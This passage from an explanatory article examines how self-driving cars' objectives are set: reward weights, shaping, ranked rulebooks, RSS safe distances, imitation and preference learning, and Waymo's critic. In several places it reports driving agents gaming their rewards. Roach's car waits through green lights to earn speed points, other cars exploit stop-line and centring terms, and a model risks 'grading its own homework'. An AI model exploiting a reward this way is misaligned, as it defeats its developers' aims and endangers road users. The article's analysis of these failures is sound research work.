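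The trained car was nevertheless much safer than this figure suggests. On a benchmark full of staged emergencies, its rate of vehicle collisions was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach, an earlier driving system trained with a more elaborate reward. For pedestrian collisions, the rates were 0.01 and 0.45. An indifference point describes which crash rates would score better than not driving, but it doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, because a car that can finish its route safely earns more reward by doing so.

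In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used Apple's simulator Gigaflow to train a single network to control all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in simulated traffic, over a total of 1.6 billion km. The reward combines terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk. The weights on these terms vary randomly between simulated road users, and the network receives each road user's weights as an input. Some drivers end up cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

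Such a driver has no single indifference point, because each setting of the weights has its own. The trained network averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation, but someone still had to pick the weights for that test. *CaRL* notes that users of this method must tune the weights after training to get a good planner. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adds that the design effort shifts to choosing the range of weights used in training. Knox and colleagues anticipated methods that leave the weights open until after learning, and advised applying their checks to the weights developers finally choose.

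Both drivers are research systems, and Jaeger and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that theirs works in a real car. Companies that run driverless taxis may use very different reward functions, and outsiders can't calculate the indifference points of those functions without knowing the weights.

### Would a large penalty keep the car parked?

A common objection to the indifference test is that a learner has to crash to improve. If a crash loses 5 million points and a successful trip earns 100, driving scores better than parking only if fewer than one trip in 50,000 ends in a crash. A beginner crashes far more often than that. The reward correctly ranks parking above its driving, so the car may learn to stay still and never get the practice it needs. Jaeger and colleagues keep their penalty small, at 1 point, for this reason.

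Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well. They also point out that no fixed, lenient penalty solves the problem, because the penalty needed to discourage crashes without keeping the car from driving rises as the car's driving improves. They propose specifying a true reward with the risk tolerance wanted on real roads, then starting training with a smaller collision penalty and raising it step by step to the true value. The leniency would be limited to training and would not be part of the final objective.

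The audit contains no experiment with this schedule, but *CaRL* describes an earlier system that is relevant to the first part of the reply. That system's reward penalised collisions and leaving the road but gave nothing for progress, so in traffic that reacts to the car, staying parked would have been the best policy. It learned to drive anyway, partly because it was also trained to imitate human drivers, and partly because of an artefact of the simulation, in which the surrounding traffic replayed recordings and would run into a stationary car.

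A small collision penalty doesn't guarantee that a car will move. When Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach with larger batches of data per update, its driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. On many routes the car stopped driving, because reward terms meant to help it learn gave it points for being in the right position and facing the right way, even when it stood still. With the simpler CaRL reward, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

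### Points for the way a car drives

Those terms are examples of reward shaping, which gives points for behaviour that developers expect to be useful instead of for the outcomes they want. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping and thought that two more arguably did. Cars earned points for staying near the lane centre, overtaking, keeping the steering wheel straight or avoiding lane changes.

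Each of these habits is usually sensible but sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Two of the rewards penalise any overlap with the oncoming lane, so a car is penalised for crossing into it to pass the delivery van even when the road ahead is visibly empty.

A fuel term can also conflict with safety, since it discourages accelerating out of danger. But people want to save fuel for its own sake, so with the right weight, giving up a little of that saving for something better is a gain. Nobody wants a centred car for its own sake, so a car that gives up safety or time to stay centred earns reward for making the drive worse.

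Eight of the ten closely studied publications used shaping, and none of them separated the shaping points from the true reward. Only two acknowledged using it. One of these, on a racing game, reported that shaping kept the cars from finding the best line round the track because they always tried to return to the centre, which Knox and colleagues count as a subtle loophole in their audit.

Shaping can be harmless if developers follow certain rules. In the best-known method, every situation s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the remaining distance to the destination. The extra points for a step are

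shaping = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Without discounting, these points add up to the potential at the end of the drive minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel. A car that drives in a circle therefore gains no extra points. If developers set the potential to zero wherever a drive ends, the extra total is the same for every drive from a given starting point, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Learning can still be faster, because the car gets a signal at every step.

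Without such safeguards, shaping can let the car collect points in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Roach's reward gives the car points for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Jaeger and colleagues found that the car sometimes learned to wait through the green, because the next red would bring more easy points with no risk of a crash. In many training runs the car later stopped doing this, but even then the fully trained car slowed down as it approached green lights.

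To test a reward function for a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest scoring a drive that contains odd behaviour, then scoring a copy with only that behaviour removed. If the original scores higher, the reward function is probably at fault and more training won't help.

Newer methods still leave loopholes. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes drivers built on Gigaflow's ideas and meant for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to give way. Removing the shaping terms doesn't fully solve the problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compared a reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road with one that added comfort and lane alignment. Cars trained on either reward rarely caused collisions among cars like themselves, but they didn't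 cope with traffic that followed a different driving model.

### Pricing outcomes in money

If trial and error is a poor way to set weights, developers need another way to compare a minute of travel time with a broken leg. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The reward would be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects. The terms would need no weights because they would all share a unit. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a car this way.

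Governments already put a price on a death, so setting one is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020. This means that removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60, not that a particular person's life is worth $11.6 million.

We can apply this method to the van by making up the remaining figures. Passing has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, and suppose one collision in 200 kills somebody. The expected cost in lives is then 58 cents, excluding injuries and damage. If a person's time is worth $18 an hour, a 20-second wait costs 10 cents per person. The car should therefore wait if it is delaying only its passenger, and pass if it is holding up at least six people.

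The prices would be open to inspection, which is an advantage over tuned weights, but many are hard to find. The value of getting partway to a pharmacy depends on whether the passenger needs urgent medicine or a snack, and the car is unlikely to know. The price of breaking a traffic law could include the fine, time in court and perhaps in prison, and the cost to the police, all of which vary by region. The collision term may already include some of that cost. Passengers' comfort has no market price, and surveys about it are intrusive and unreliable. Knox and colleagues wonder whether it would be better to observe if passengers use the service again.

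Putting the terms in a common unit also doesn't settle whether they should be added together. If a successful trip means reaching the destination without a collision, both conditions have to hold, and no sum of separate terms expresses that.

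## Can safety be ranked above other aims instead of weighed against them?

Developers can rank the aims instead of adding them together, so that no gain in speed or comfort makes up for a loss of safety. The strictest version is a lexicographic ordering, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. The software compares two plans on the most important aim and turns to the next aim only if they tie, so developers don't have to decide how many points to deduct for a collision. If collision risk comes first and delay second, the car behind the delivery van waits whenever passing is even slightly riskier, whether the wait is 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

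### Rulebooks

Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy introduced a more flexible ranking, the rulebook, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule gives every possible outcome a number, which is 0 if the outcome complies and grows with the violation. The rulebook ranks the rules but can leave some pairs unranked. An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if

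for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does

When every rule has its own rank, this is the lexicographic ordering.

Censi and colleagues apply the definition to a blocked lane. The rule against staying blocked comes first and path length comes last. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle come between them, and neither is ranked above the other. Squeezing past within the lane and crossing the line to leave more room are both better than stopping, but neither is better than the other. Developers who want a definite answer have to put one of the two rules first, and that choice decided the car's path in the overtaking test described earlier. Unlike hard constraints, a rulebook can't rule out every plan, because it treats some outcomes as worse than others but forbids none.

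Someone still has to decide how to measure each violation. A speed-limit rule can count only the time above the limit, which treats 1 km/h over and 30 km/h over alike, or it can multiply that time by the excess speed. A clearance rule needs a minimum distance. Developers can also add up violations of rules of equal rank, which brings back weights within that rank. In nuTonomy's test of a lane change near an intersection, changing one such weight changed the car's path.

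The order itself can contain a moral judgement that is easy to overlook. In another nuTonomy test, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path left more distance to brake and made the impact slower. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed.

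In 2019 nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, including rules as minor as not scaring farm animals. They considered every priority below human safety open to discussion, and argued that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the rules and priorities for safety and liability.

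### Hard limits and safe distances

Another way to protect safety is to set a limit on risk and optimise everything else within it:

minimise delay, subject to collision risk ≤ limit

In the earlier van example, passing had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. If the limit on collision risk is 1 in 50,000, the car passes, and if it is 1 in 200,000, the car waits. Waymo's onboard validation layer applies limits of this general kind.

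The designer has to choose both the limit and what it covers, because a small risk per manoeuvre adds up over distance. If the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of a crash per manoeuvre, a car that makes ten manoeuvres per kilometre and takes the full permitted risk each time would crash about once every 100,000 km, which is only slightly less often than the sober 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the earlier comparison.

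Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the probability with assumptions about what other road users might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal obligation to act with reasonable care when an action could harm others. RSS has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

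For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerating at a in the meantime, and then brakes at b_min. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

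Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s² and b_min is 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the safe distance is 25.7 metres. If developers assume it brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the distance falls to 21.0 metres, but the rear car may then hit a front car that brakes at 8 m/s². If they assume the front car could stop instantly, the distance rises to 39.8 metres.

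If the assumptions of RSS hold, a car that responds as it requires whenever the gap becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to confirm this for movement along the lane. The proof can't establish that real drivers stay within the assumed limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that cautious assumptions cover more cases but make the car extremely defensive, and they want regulation to set the assumed values.

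That decision is partly social. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021 for level 3 systems, already fixes some assumptions of this kind. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation uses two models of a driver's reaction to an emergency to separate crashes the system must avoid from those it can only make less severe. IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, an Arizona project that draws on RSS, aims to derive values for safety measures from recordings of ordinary US driving. Recordings are a sensible source of realistic values, but using them makes today's driving habits the standard of reasonable care.

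RSS also does not rank the manoeuvres it permits. A car passing the van at 5 m/s while another approaches at 10 m/s needs a gap of about 33 metres, assuming that the passing car brakes at 4 m/s², the oncoming car brakes at 3 m/s² and the other values stay the same. With a larger gap, RSS permits both passing and waiting, so the car needs an objective function to choose between them. The planner that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose uses a learned estimate of each action's long-term value.

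### Testing a ranking against human judgement

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, compared a rulebook with people's opinions of driving. Most of the team worked at Motional, a self-driving company. They created 92 simulated traffic scenes with several ways of driving through each, then showed pairs of videos of the same scene to 65 people with North American driving experience and asked them to pick the more reasonable drive. They collected 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs and used a statistical model to work out which drive in each pair the crowd favoured.

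Experts had written 14 rules and ranked them without seeing these data. The rulebook could not compare 118 pairs, mostly because those comparisons depended on the unranked rules about clearance to the left and right. The researchers trained a small decision tree to settle those pairs. They also trained other models on the same 14 violation scores.

| Source of the judgement | Agreement with the crowd |
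|---|---|
| Rulebook, on the pairs it could compare | 78.9% |
| Rulebook plus decision tree, on all pairs | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |

The logistic regression is in effect a weighted sum of rule violations, with weights fitted to the crowd's choices. The expert ranking did almost as well with only the decision tree fitted. When participants were nearly unanimous, the rulebook and tree together agreed with them 86.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% when opinion was almost evenly split.

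In one pair of outcomes from the test, the car hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle. The rulebook selected hitting the vehicle, which 29 of 34 participants also preferred, but the logistic regression and the random forest selected hitting the pedestrian, a mistake that a ranking rules out. In another pair, similar to the choice at the delivery van, the car either drove much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 participants preferred straying, but the rulebook selected the near miss because it gave the correct side of the road strict priority over clearance.

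The test covered only sunny weather, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other road users didn't react to the car. Speed and comfort are also hard to judge from videos. The results are evidence of which drives look reasonable, but they don't show which drives are safe.

### Orders that change with the situation

One fixed order may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 rules into groups and ranks the groups, so that developers can rearrange a few groups instead of choosing among more than 10³⁵ possible orders of individual rules. For an ambulance on duty, they might rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road. For a car with weak brakes, they might give greater priority to keeping its distance.

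On the Reasonable Crowd data, their standard ranking agreed with the crowd 80.9% of the time. Choosing a separate ranking for each scene raised this to about 86%, but they appear to have tuned and scored each ranking on the same pairs, so part of the gain may come from overfitting. One of the changes does make sense. When pedestrians walked close to the car, the standard ranking favoured swerving away to restore the clearance, while most participants wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves.

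The wording of a rule also affected the verdicts. When Chang and colleagues checked only whether the car's centre, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, 69 verdicts changed even though the ranking stayed the same.

Some values may have no order. Astrid Rakow and colleagues give the example of arriving on time and saving energy in AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025). Punctuality may come first on the way to an important meeting and saving energy on a leisure trip, while in other situations neither takes precedence. They propose specifying which order applies in which situation, and letting the car make a context-dependent trade-off or refer the decision to the passenger or a fleet manager. Referring the decision may work for choosing a route, but there is no time for a person to respond when the car is about to pull out round a van.

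### Combining ranked rules with learning

Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number to optimize, so developers have to turn the ranking into one. The conversion can be exact when each rule is either broken or not. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of lower-ranked rules, and add up the weights of the broken rules. With four fully ranked rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule adds 8 and breaking all the others adds only 7, so breaking the top rule always counts as worse. But when violations vary in size, no fixed weights can preserve a strict ranking, because a large violation of a low rule can outweigh a tiny violation of a high one.

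The reward Abouelazm and colleagues used in training has this limitation, as the red-light example showed. Each level of its hierarchy from progress down counts for a fixed fraction of the level above. Rulebooks often put progress last, but this hierarchy ranks it higher to keep the car moving. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trains a driving model with explicit traffic rules but doesn't rank them. Its rule reward averages the scores of all applicable rules, so good compliance with one can offset poor compliance with another.

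A ranking can also operate outside training. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses ranked rules to compare candidate trajectories before the car executes one, whether a learned or a hand-written planner proposed them. The ranking then holds exactly among those candidates, but it can't improve a poor set.

### Does "safety first" keep the car parked?

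If safety strictly outranks every other aim, a car that is safest when parked should never be driven. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar point about highways with more than two lanes, where a car cannot guarantee that the vehicles around it won't hit it. They write that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

Strict priority is also a problem once the car is moving, because estimated risks are rarely exactly equal and so the lower-ranked aims almost never affect the decision. A difference in risk of one in a billion would justify any delay, even though the estimates are far less precise than that.

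The obvious remedy is a tolerance band, which treats small differences in risk as ties. Suppose the car behind the van has these options, with new made-up figures:

| Option | Collision risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 1 in a million | 30 seconds |
| Let the cyclist by, then pass | 2 in a million | 20 seconds |
| Pass now | 3 in a million | 10 seconds |

The rule compares options by risk first. If two risks differ by less than 1.5 in a million, they count as tied, and the option with the shorter delay ranks higher. Passing later therefore ranks above waiting, because the risks tie and passing later saves 10 seconds. Passing now ranks above passing later for the same reason. But waiting ranks above passing now, because waiting is safer by 2 in a million. Each option ranks below another, so none is best.

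The car's choice would then depend on the order in which the planner compares the options. If it first compares waiting with passing later, and then compares the winner with passing now, it passes now. If it starts with the two ways of passing, it waits. If it starts with waiting and passing now, it passes later. A planner that updates its plan several times a second could keep switching between options.

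### Thresholds, limits and partial orders

A fixed threshold breaks the circle. Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a threshold and counts only the risk above it:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

Each option now has a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives, and Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting preferences can't be circular. With a threshold of 2.5 in a million, waiting and passing later both have an excess of zero, so the car passes later because that causes less delay. With a threshold of 1.5 it waits, and with a threshold of 3 it passes now. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) turns this into a search that works through the rules in order, and confirms that once a plan is below a threshold, making it even safer doesn't improve its score under that rule.

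An absolute risk limit also prevents circular rankings, because it only divides the options into permitted and forbidden ones. But a limit of 0.5 in a million would forbid all three options, so the car would need a fallback. One fallback is to count excess risk, in which case the car would wait, because waiting exceeds the limit least.

Another reply is to treat options that differ only slightly in risk as unranked instead of tied. Waiting is then better than passing now, but passing later is neither better nor worse than either. This partial order has no circle and eliminates only passing now. The software still has to choose between waiting and passing later. If it takes the fastest remaining option, its choice between passing now and passing later depends on whether the car can also wait. When the car can only pass now or pass later, it passes now. Adding the option of waiting eliminates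 passing now, so the car passes later, although neither way of passing has changed.

Thresholds can matter more than the ranking, because the same ranking can produce different behaviour under different thresholds. Wongpiromsarn gives an example, with made-up probabilities, in which a car approaches pedestrians on a pavement at 15 m/s and its top rule is always to avoid hitting them. If the car carries on, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting one. If it brakes gently, the chance is 1 in 100, because some pedestrians take the braking as an invitation to cross, but the impact would be slower. Stopping hard or moving a metre sideways avoids any collision. If developers tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance, the car carries on. With a stricter limit, it stops hard or moves sideways, depending on how far the lane-keeping rule lets it stray. If developers instead judge each option by its worst outcome,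 and tolerate the slower impact but not the faster one, the car brakes gently, even though it is then ten times as likely to hit someone as if it carried on.

The van figures show how a threshold implies an exchange rate between time and risk. Moving from waiting to passing later saves 10 seconds and adds a risk of 1 in a million, and so does moving from passing later to passing now. A weighted sum with a penalty of 1 point per second treats the two steps alike. Waiting scores best if the collision penalty is above 10 million points, and passing now scores best if it is below. The threshold of 2.5 in a million allows the first step but not the second. Extra risk has no weight up to the threshold, and beyond it no time saving is large enough to justify more risk.

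Ranking is still an improvement in one respect, because anyone who reads the list can see which aim gives way in a conflict and which rule settled a particular choice. But a developer who says only that safety comes first has not disclosed how much risk the car accepts, which depends on the thresholds, how the software measures risk and the assumptions about other road users.

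## Where is the objective when a car learns from driving data and ratings?

A car that learns by copying drivers or satisfying raters may have no ranked list of rules to inspect, but it still has to choose whether to wait behind a delivery van or pass it. Its developers influence that choice when they decide which recordings to keep, what to ask the raters and which driving to penalize.

### Which drives does the car copy?

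The simplest kind of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to match the actions in recorded drives. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, give the usual measure of its error:

error = average of (policy's action − recorded driver's action)²

This formula can favour an action that no driver took. If half the recorded drivers stay behind the van and half move 3 metres left to pass it, moving 1.5 metres left gives the smallest error, but may take the car into the corner of the van. Developers can avoid this by having the policy assign a probability to each of many possible actions, learned from how often the recorded drivers took each one.

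Those frequencies depend on which recordings the developers keep. Suppose 700 of 1,000 recorded drivers passed the van and 300 waited. A policy that copies them passes 70% of the time. If the developers delete 500 of the passes because the drivers illegally crossed a solid centre line, 200 passes and 300 waits remain, and the policy passes 40% of the time. If the car always takes the most likely action, deleting those recordings switches it from always passing to always waiting.

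Nvidia, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, filters some of its data in this way. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model built from 80,000 hours of recordings from 25 countries. For part of the data, annotators discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving, then write down the reason for each driving decision in the remaining clips. The developers also balance the number of clips across types of scene, such as stopping for a red light or yielding to a pedestrian, so the mix of scenes in this part of the training data differs from the mix on the road.

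The choice of clips can have a large effect. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained policies on Waymo recordings of human driving in San Francisco. They ranked the scenes by how likely Waymo's planner was to have a collision or near miss in them. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on all the training scenes collided or left the road in 9.7% of the hardest 1% of test scenes. That rate fell to 5.8% with training on only the hardest 10% of scenes, but was 7.7% with training on only the hardest 1%.

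Imitation also gives little guidance outside the recorded situations. A small steering error can put the car somewhere no recorded driver has been, where its next error is likely to be larger. *SimWAM* (2026) adds that matching recorded drives is only an indirect measure of driving quality.

### Inferring a reward from what drivers do

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded driving. Many rewards fit, including one that gives zero points for everything, since any driving is then optimal. A common version, which Zhu and Zhao describe, narrows the choice by assuming that

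probability of a drive is proportional to e^(reward of the drive)

Drivers usually choose the option with the higher reward, but not always. For two options, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the shares of drivers who choose each one. Suppose 73% of drivers pass the van when they expect to wait 20 seconds, and half pass when they expect to wait 10 seconds. The reward for passing is then higher than the reward for waiting by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point, in the first case, and the two rewards are equal in the second. If every second of waiting lowers the reward by the same amount, that amount is 0.1 points, and passing lowers the reward by 1 point, as much as 10 seconds of waiting.

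This implies an exchange rate that no engineer wrote down. But the 1 point covers everything drivers dislike about passing, including the danger, the illegality and the effort. If these always occur together in the recordings, more data won't separate them. The method also assumes that drivers judge the situation correctly. A driver who misjudges the speed of an oncoming cyclist looks the same in the data as one who doesn't mind the risk.

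Early methods were slow because they had to recompute the best policy for every candidate reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning avoids this by training a second network to distinguish the car's driving from human driving. The car receives reward when the second network classifies its driving as human, so the objective is to resemble the recorded drivers.

### Turning raters' choices into points

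In preference learning, raters compare two clips and choose the better one, which allows them to prefer driving that they couldn't or wouldn't do themselves. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) gives the standard formula for turning these choices into a reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards that a neural network gives the two clips. If they are equal, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 73% of raters prefer a quick pass to a wait, the trained network gives the pass about 1 point more than the wait, as in the example with drivers.

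These points measure how consistently people prefer one clip, not how much better it is. If 99% of raters dislike a clip in which the car jolts as it brakes, the jolt lowers the reward by 4.6 points. If only 73% notice that a car passed too close to a cyclist, the close pass lowers the reward by 1 point. A car trained on this reward would make four close passes to avoid one jolt.

The reward also depends on how the question is worded. *The Ethical Decision Head* asks which clip shows the more ethically appropriate actions, while the Reasonable Crowd experiment asked which drive was more reasonable. Asking about comfort would produce a different reward, even with the same clips.

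Engineers can also use the comparisons to learn new factors, in addition to setting the weights on factors they chose. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) added a factor that a neural network learned from comparisons. The resulting reward predicted people's choices in a driving task better than the hand-chosen factors alone. But each comparison yields only one bit of information, because it shows only which option the person preferred (*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, 2020).

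### Why ratings barely price a rare crash

In the earlier example, passing the van had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. If raters watch 10,000 clips of the manoeuvre, there is a 90% chance that none of the clips shows a collision.

Suppose raters make 100,000 comparisons between passing and waiting, and would choose the pass in 73,000 of them if nobody ever crashed. One crash changes at most one choice, which lowers the fitted difference by at most about 0.00005 points, so passing still scores almost exactly 1 point more than waiting. To make waiting score as well as passing, the reward would have to deduct about 100,000 points for a crash.

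Developers could simulate crashes and ask raters about those clips separately, but almost everyone will prefer the clip without a crash, so the answers don't show how much worse the crash is. If raters reject the crash in all of a million comparisons, a difference of 14 points predicts less than one dissenting choice, and a difference of 100,000 points fits those choices about as well. The size of the penalty would then depend on technical settings, such as when the developers stop training. With a difference of 14 points, the car would pass the van unless the risk of a crash was at least 1 in 14.

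Raters can mark down passes that look dangerous, and because near misses are much more common than crashes, their ratings can teach a car to leave more room. But to set the right penalty, raters would need to know how often such passes lead to a crash, and they can't learn that from watching the clips.

Imitation data has a similar gap. A data set of 100,000 recorded passes would contain about one crash, and a filter for unsafe driving would delete it. The car would then learn how cautious to be only from drivers who didn't crash.

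### Adding a written penalty

One solution is to let the data teach ordinary driving and write the safety terms by hand. Lu and colleagues combined the two in a single objective:

objective = expected reward + λ × similarity to human driving

The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. The reward consists of only two penalties, one that starts when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle and one that starts when it comes within a metre of the road's edge. The reward has no terms for progress, comfort or traffic law, so the car has to learn these from the human drivers.

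The table compares four methods, all trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure means the car collided or left the road during a 10-second simulation.

| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
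| Safety reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Behaviour cloning plus safety reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method reduced failures by 38% compared with adversarial imitation. Across all scenes, it did no better than adversarial imitation, and its car covered less distance. Training on the safety reward alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration. In one scene, the resulting car slowed in an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind.

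Lu and colleagues suggest that adversarial imitation led to more small scrapes because it has no explicit penalty for collisions. An otherwise realistic drive that clips another car still looks largely human. The simulated traffic followed recordings, so some collisions happened only because other vehicles couldn't react. In a smaller set of tests, adding a little reward for progress made the car travel much farther with little loss of safety, while adding a large one made its driving worse. Lu and colleagues chose the balance between imitation and reward by trial and error, so although much of the car's behaviour came from human drivers, engineers still decided how much safety could override it.

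### How Waymo's raters take off points

Waymo has published a data set with both human ratings and the grading rules behind them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 4,021 twenty-second recordings of rare situations, such as animals on the road or a cyclist losing control. From one batch of 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic rules selected 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about a third of that.

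For each rated scene, a model generates up to 64 trajectories. Software reduces these to about a dozen, from which raters choose three, including at least one good one. Each starts with 10 points, and the raters take off points for faults:

- 2 points for each major fault, meaning a fault in safety, legality or reaction time
- 1 point for each minor fault, meaning unnecessary braking or inefficient driving

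These deductions set an explicit exchange rate between faults. A trajectory with one safety fault scores 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together, as they often would in a crash. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory, but a trajectory with a single safety fault would score well above that based on the listed deductions alone.

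The benchmark gives a new plan the score of the best-rated trajectory that it closely follows. The score falls as the plan moves away from that trajectory, but never below 4. Poutine, an entry in Waymo's 2025 competition, used this score as its reward in reinforcement learning. If passing the van scores 10, waiting scores 9 because it is inefficient, and a crash scores 4, passing has the higher average score as long as the chance of a crash is below 1 in 6.

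Raters also see what the other road users did next. They can judge whether a trajectory would have hit the oncoming cyclist in the recording, but the possibility that a cyclist could have appeared affects the rating only if they consider the pass unsafe even though none did. So a risky plan looks better when the recorded situation turned out well.

Even so, the ratings measure something that imitation misses. Across 19 competition entries, plans closer to the recorded drive tended to get slightly better ratings, but there were clear exceptions. Poutine scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded drive as its reward, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the choice of reward, but the two systems also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect.

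Some learned graders reproduce a score that engineers wrote. *IRL-VLA* (2025) trains a network to predict driving metrics, then takes their weighted sum. It leaves out one comfort measure because calculating it requires two simulations of each scene. *DriveReward* (2026) also trains a grader that can predict the NAVSIM score. Using its predictions as a reward raised a policy's driving score on another benchmark from 40.2 to 51.4. Such a grader can work where the original calculation is slow or lacks data, but it keeps the formula's weights and adds its own errors.

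### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

*WOD-E2E* is a research benchmark, so Waymo doesn't necessarily use the same deductions for its taxis. Waymo's posts of December 2025 and August 2026 describe the company's own training system, which has two loops. The inner loop is the simulated training described earlier. In the outer loop, the critic searches records of real drives for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, adds them to the training data and tests the retrained model in simulation. It releases the new version only if it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

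As Waymo's driverless mileage has overtaken its manual mileage, the critic has probably come to set more of the standard for good driving, and selected human drivers less. Suppose the critic flags every wait of more than 15 seconds behind a stopped van, and Waymo adds alternatives in which the car passes sooner. The fleet will then learn to pass sooner. If the critic instead flags passes with less than 1.5 metres of clearance, the fleet will learn to wait more often or leave more room. These thresholds are made up, but any real ones would help determine how much delay the cars accept for extra safety.

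The critic rates driving on comfort as well as safety and legality. Waymo describes it as a safeguard against the driving model "grading its own homework". But both models are adapted from the same foundation model, so they could share some mistakes. If both misjudge how fast cyclists approach, the critic may approve the passing maneuvers that most need correction.

The validation layer in the car still checks each trajectory separately. Waymo says this layer also uses AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, so it may contain learned judgements as well as fixed limits.

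Engineers can also use the simulator to test the balance between caution and progress directly. Waymo writes that its engineers can replay a recorded situation to see whether the car could safely have driven "more confidently instead of yielding". A company that ran this test on many scenes could estimate how much time its cars lose for a given reduction in risk.

In its posts, Waymo doesn't give the weights, the grading standards or the limits in the validation layer. It also doesn't explain there how the critic compares a jerky stop with a close pass, or how many complaints about hesitation would justify a change. Waymo uses feedback from riders and local communities to find things to improve, but riders may want a quicker trip while residents want the car to wait. The company doesn't describe in the posts how it settles such conflicts.

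### What other companies have published

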